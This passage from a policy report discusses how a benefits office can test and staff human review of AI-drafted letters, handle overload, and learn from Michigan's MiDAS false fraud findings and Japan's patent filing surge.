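| May and November | Prepare 96 letters, half of them faulty, for the three-hour tests without AI | 48 |

The total is 332 hours, or 4.2% of the team's checking time. With the letters and the practice minimum, it keeps the reviewers busy about 86% of the time. Two neighbouring offices could re-review each other's letters, which would make the second check more independent without extra resources. The planted errors add fewer than one faulty letter in a hundred, so they should hardly change how alert reviewers are.

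The office should write down in January what it will do with each result. In its guidance, the regulator asks for a test plan with the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and for a report to senior management. This office might aim for reviewers to catch 70% of planted errors overall and 60% of omissions, and promise to lengthen the check if they fall clearly short. It should not promise to rank its reviewers, because each will see about 17 planted errors a year and would take almost 13 years to reach the 214 needed to assess an airport screener.

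The three-hour tests are similarly coarse. Pooled across the team, 96 letters give an unaided d′ with a standard error of about 0.35. That is enough to tell whether reviewers can still work without the software, but detecting a slow decline would take several years of results.

Suppose that by December the reviewers have caught 78 of the 100 planted errors, including 37 of the 40 wrong figures but only 24 of the 40 omissions. The office has met both targets. The override log lists 54 justified returns a month. Re-review has found errors in nine of the 300 approved letters, or 3%. Reviewers approve about 1,300 letters a month as drafted, so about 39 of those are wrong. The reviewers are therefore catching 54 of roughly 93 real errors a month, or 58%.

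The sample is small, so the true figure could be from about 43% to 75%. It could also be lower, because re-reviewers miss errors too. Still, the real mistakes are probably harder to spot than the planted ones, as they were at the airport. The office should give the auditor both numbers, use the 58% to estimate how many wrong letters reach households, and model next year's planted errors on the nine its reviewers missed.

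## When there are more drafts than reviewers can check

The benefits office's 27 reviewers have 2,970 hours a month and need about 2,690 of them for letters, samples and practice. Suppose a yearly review of awards raises the number of letters that need a full check from 5,000 to 7,000 a month, and all the extra letters cut or end a benefit. The review load then rises to about 3,420 hours and the coverage ratio falls to 0.87. The office is 450 hours short each month, which is the time needed for about 1,230 full checks.

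If nobody decides how to handle this, the reviewers will probably check each letter faster, as patent examiners did when their hours fell. The office has six better options:

| Response | When it suits | Who may choose it | What the office publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a queue form | Short peaks; letters that can wait | Team manager, up to a set waiting time | Number waiting and age of the oldest letter |
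| Bring in qualified staff | Any shortage | Team manager | Hours borrowed, and from which work |
| Slow the AI drafting | Optional documents; caseworkers who are qualified to check | Head of the office | What it has stopped drafting |
| Check less thoroughly | Letters that a second letter can put right | Head of the department, in writing, with an end date | Which letters, the old and new checks, and the extra errors expected |
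| Write by hand | Unreliable drafts; small numbers | Head of the office | Number of letters and effect on waiting times |
| Suspend the tool | Too many errors in re-review; faulty checking software | Any review manager may stop it; only someone outside the team may restart it | Reason, date, and letters already sent that need a second look |

Borrowing staff does the least harm, but the office needs four full-time people who already meet the practice minimum, such as former reviewers or reviewers from a neighbouring office. The Japan Patent Office passes some applications between its examination departments. According to its *令和6年度改善提言に関する特許審査の取組状況* (2026), a team led by managers from the department that sent the work explains that field's standards to the examiners who receive it. The patent office also paid outside searchers for about 120,000 searches for earlier inventions.

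Slowing the drafting of decisions mostly moves the wait from the review queue to the caseworker's desk, because the same number of households still need a decision. It does help with briefings, because some are then never written and so need no review.

If the office has to cut back on checking, it should start with ordinary approvals. Dropping the five-minute check on the 7,000 approvals, while still checking 299 of them in full, frees about 560 hours, which is more than the shortage. Some wrong amounts will get through. Taking four minutes off every full check would save about as much time, but the extra mistakes would be in letters that take money away.

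Writing a letter by hand takes 45 minutes of staff time, compared with 27 minutes for an AI draft and its check, but it makes sense when the drafts have become unreliable. Suspending the tool requires the same extra time, and offices under M-25-21 may have to do it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan automated decisions about unemployment fraud and cut the staff who could have checked them. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, which compared claimant and employer records to look for fraud. As the $47 million system came in, the state laid off hundreds of staff who had investigated fraud claims, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

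MiDAS sent a questionnaire to an electronic mailbox that the person might have had no reason to open, and allowed 10 days for a reply. It then sent a letter charging the person with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the state began taking money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that in most cases no human had reviewed the case at any step.

Many of the fraud findings arose because employers reported pay by the quarter and the agency wrongly averaged it across the weeks. Someone who earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $300 a week throughout, so a truthful claim of no earnings would look false. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through its review,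 reported that this kind of averaging featured in 72% of reversals. Northern Express described a claimant with a part-time job who was paid every two weeks and halved each payment to report weekly income. The employer had reported the actual pay for each week, the figures didn't match, and the claimant took a year and a half to clear the charge.

The state went back over 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and gave the results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the review reversed 85%. In the other 22,589, the computer had referred the case to an investigator, and the review reversed 44%. (The 93% that often appears in accounts of the case comes from an earlier review of only some of the findings, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)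 reported.)

Cases with human involvement were reversed far less often, but investigators weren't assigned cases at random, so some of the gap may reflect which cases they got. A 44% reversal rate is also very poor for decisions that a person has looked at. Most of the people cleared of fraud had received money they were not entitled to, but without intending to deceive anyone. MiDAS matched records and did not write free text, so these error rates can't be applied to AI-drafted letters.

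The agency also created much of its workload by choosing to reopen old claims just after it had cut its investigators. A state lawyer told a court that MiDAS had reassessed claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. By September 2014, older cases made up a third of the agency's work, according to Government Technology.

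### Automatic triggers and waivers

The computer-only findings continued for 22 months, until August 2015. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals. A rule that stopped the system whenever appeals overturned more than half of the findings in a quarter would probably have ended it much sooner. If the choice is left to a senior official, that official has to admit that the new system isn't working in order to stop it.

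An automatic rule can also do harm. If a factory closes and 3,000 people claim benefits in a week, a rule that halts drafting would delay payments just when people need them. Managers can also get round a trigger by shortening the official checking time, which raises the coverage ratio without adding any reviewers. M-25-21 takes the opposite approach, with its waivers for safeguards that would impede critical operations. A combined rule could read:

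1. Every week the office calculates its coverage ratio, using the checking times from its latest timing study.
2. If the ratio stays below 1 for four weeks, the document system stops producing optional documents. The head of the office must choose a response from the table within five working days and publish it.
3. If the head makes no choice, the system limits AI drafts to the number reviewers can check.
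4. An official outside the department may suspend lines 2 and 3 once, for 30 days, by publishing the reason and the expected number of letters that will go out without a proper check.
5. Nobody may waive the full check on a letter that accuses someone of fraud or takes a benefit away.

### Work that arrives from outside

The benefits office can forecast its load because a limited number of households apply. Offices that accept patent applications, public comments or information requests can't, because AI lets one person send hundreds of them and make each one longer. Public comments are the easiest to handle, because the agency doesn't owe each writer a separate decision and can group duplicates and sample the rest. Each information request, however, needs its own answer, often by a legal deadline.

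Hiring alone doesn't keep up for long. Naito calculates that when the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity is enough for only 2.6 years. Capacity then has to double again to cover the next 2.6. Slowing the growth is more effective. At 15% a year, the same doubling would last five years.

Naito therefore proposes limiting what reviewers must accept, without anyone judging the content. Each submitter proves their identity and gets an allowance of submissions per period. Software counts features such as pages, claims and references, and scores each submission by how its counts compare with those of a typical submission in that field. A patent application with twice the usual number of claims and four times the usual length would score 2 × 4 = 8 if both features had equal weight. Submissions within the allowance and below a threshold go straight into the queue. For the others, the submitter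 must first wait at an office that checks their identity. The wait might be two hours or, if the score is over the threshold, two hours multiplied by the score divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 2, the application scoring 8 would require an eight-hour wait. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours a week, and whatever they don't finish carries over.

Naito's scheme makes applicants wait instead of charging them a fee, because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other applicants. But waiting is hardest for people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people on low incomes, and a company can pay others to wait. Naito uses the scheme to show that such a limit is possible, and doesn't recommend it as it stands. The safeguards would include a maximum wait, hardship waivers, priority for urgent cases and a legal filing date that doesn't depend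 on the queue.

In Naito's simulation, the identity-based allowance and the score together delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. That figure depends on assumed ranges, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to beat the score within about six years. The allowance was more reliable than the score, and it never did worse than hiring alone if running it took no money from hiring.

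### The Japanese patent surge

The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, up from 30,507 in November, according to its *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The office reported that the number fell back to 20,776 in January. Naito cites trade press that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The office's *特許特別会計の財政運営状況等* (2026) attributes the year's 16.3% rise in filings to mass filing by one unnamed company.

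SoftBank Group's published applications rose from 252 in 2023 to 10,600 in 2025 and 18,315 by August 2026, according to Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026). Toyota, the largest applicant in 2024, had 5,825. An annual limit of 6,000 per applicant would therefore not have affected the traditional big filers but would have cut SoftBank's number sharply, unless it filed through subsidiaries.

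The surge had not reached the examiners by spring 2026, so a limit on filing in December would have come before the examiners needed it. Japan examines an application only if someone requests it within three years of filing and pays a fee, which Naito gives as 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim. Requests for examination fell by 2.4% in the fiscal year, to 221,000. Applicants still wait 9.1 months on average for a first response, according to Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office publishes its yearly status report for 2026* (2026).

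Japan's patent examiners may later have more applications than they can check. If applicants ask for examination of 50,000 extra applications, requests would rise by nearly a quarter over a normal year. At the present rate of about 132 requests per examiner, the extra work would take 380 examiners a full year, and the office has 1,668, one fewer than the year before. With ten claims per application, the fees would come to 8.9 billion yen, which might put off even a large company. AI tools could speed up the examiners too, but officials must verify AI-generated material under a framework the office adopted in July 2026 (Sekiguchi, 2026, *Japan patent office sets AI rules for patent, trademark examinations*), and that also takes time.

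Japan has already had success with a narrower limit. Since April 2022 it has banned patent claims that refer to several other claims that themselves refer to several more, partly to reduce examiners' workload. The share of applications using this format fell from about 65% to 2.6%, and applicants can check for it with a free tool before they file. Most of the burden falls on foreign applicants, because other countries accept the format.

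Broader limits meet more resistance. In 2007 the US patent office issued a rule limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, then rescinded it in 2009 after a court challenge. A cap on information requests would probably meet similar objections, since journalists and campaigners have good reasons to send many.

### When waiting does more harm than mistakes

Any queue or limit makes somebody wait. A family without income can fall behind on the rent while reviewers carefully check its file. It might be better off with a decision tomorrow that has a 90% chance of being right, and a quick appeal if it is wrong, than with a nearly perfect decision in two months.

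Naito replies that an overloaded office is already rationing its attention. It skims, or it relies on an applicant's reputation, and the people harmed by the missed errors never appear in its records. That is a good reason to ration openly, but it doesn't settle how long a delay is worth accepting. For a household claiming a benefit for the first time, a rough rule is:

longest delay worth accepting = extra share of wrong decisions × average weeks without money per wrong decision

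Suppose a fast process wrongly refuses 10% of eligible households and a careful one wrongly refuses 2%, so the fast process wrongly refuses 8 more of every 100 eligible households. A wrongly refused household that appeals gets its money four weeks later, and one that does not appeal goes without for a year.

| Share of wrongly refused households that appeal | Average weeks lost per wrong refusal | Longest delay worth accepting |
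|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 0.3 weeks |
| Half | 28 | 2.2 weeks |
| One in ten | 47 | 3.8 weeks |

If careful checking creates a six-week queue, the fast process is better for first claims even when hardly anybody appeals, because the delay affects every household and mistakes affect one in ten. This calculation treats a year without money as only 52 times as bad as a week without it, so it understates the harm to a family that loses its home.

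The result depends on how many people appeal, and few did in Michigan. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, while the later review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have corrected only about one wrong finding in ten. The state auditor found that the agency did not give people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. An office that relies on quick appeals should use its re-review sample to find out what share of wrongly refused households appeal.

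Speed is much less useful when the letter takes something away. If an office waits before cutting a benefit, reclaiming money or alleging fraud, the household usually keeps its money in the meantime, while a hasty mistake does it serious harm. The benefits office's 2,000 extra letters are all of this kind, so it can let them queue, keep paying at the old rate, and decide first claims on time. The office will overpay some households as a result, and it should estimate the overpayments and publish the figure with the length of the queue.

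Naito suggests a similar comparison for limits on intake. For a limit to be worthwhile, the yearly harm from superficial review, multiplied by the years of proper review gained, has to exceed the losses the limit causes for applicants and the office. Naito hasn't estimated either amount for any field.

### Who can enforce a limit

In Michigan, outside enforcement came late. The auditor reported in February and April 2016, months after the agency had stopped making findings by computer alone. A lawsuit over the system led to an agreement in early 2017, and the agency said it would keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). A lawyer for claimants worried that some people whose old claims the system had reopened would have no remedy.

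Auditors can see the whole system, and they could act earlier if the office had to send them its coverage ratio every quarter, along with the checking times it is based on. Courts can order repayment or stop a practice, but usually only after someone has worked out what went wrong and sued.

Staff notice an overload first. If a collective agreement includes the workload limit, a reviewer can refuse the nineteenth standard letter of the day, and the union can file a grievance without showing that any household suffered. But because a union represents its members, it may accept a higher limit in return for better pay. The agreement should therefore base the limit on accuracy, and any increase should require both a new timing study and the union's consent.

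### Booking the savings

Many shortages of reviewers start with budget decisions. The benefits office sends 12,000 letters a month, and each takes 45 minutes to write without AI. With AI, a caseworker needs five minutes to prepare each request, so drafting time falls by 8,000 hours a month. At 110 working hours a month per person, that equals about 73 posts.

Checking, sampling and practice use 2,690 of those hours, which leaves 5,310, or about 48 posts. A finance department that counts the full saving as soon as the tool arrives will plan to cut 73 posts. That is 25 too many, or nearly the whole review team of 27, and the office will not have enough staff left to review the drafts.

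The office should therefore count savings only after subtracting the checking time it has measured, and only once the tool has run long enough to include a busy season, say a year. Until then, it can move caseworkers to other duties instead of cutting their posts, so that it can call them back when drafts pile up. The office should also subtract the cost of wrong letters from the savings. Michigan had to refund more than $20.8 million, over two-fifths of the price of the system, and pay staff to recheck the 62,784 cases.
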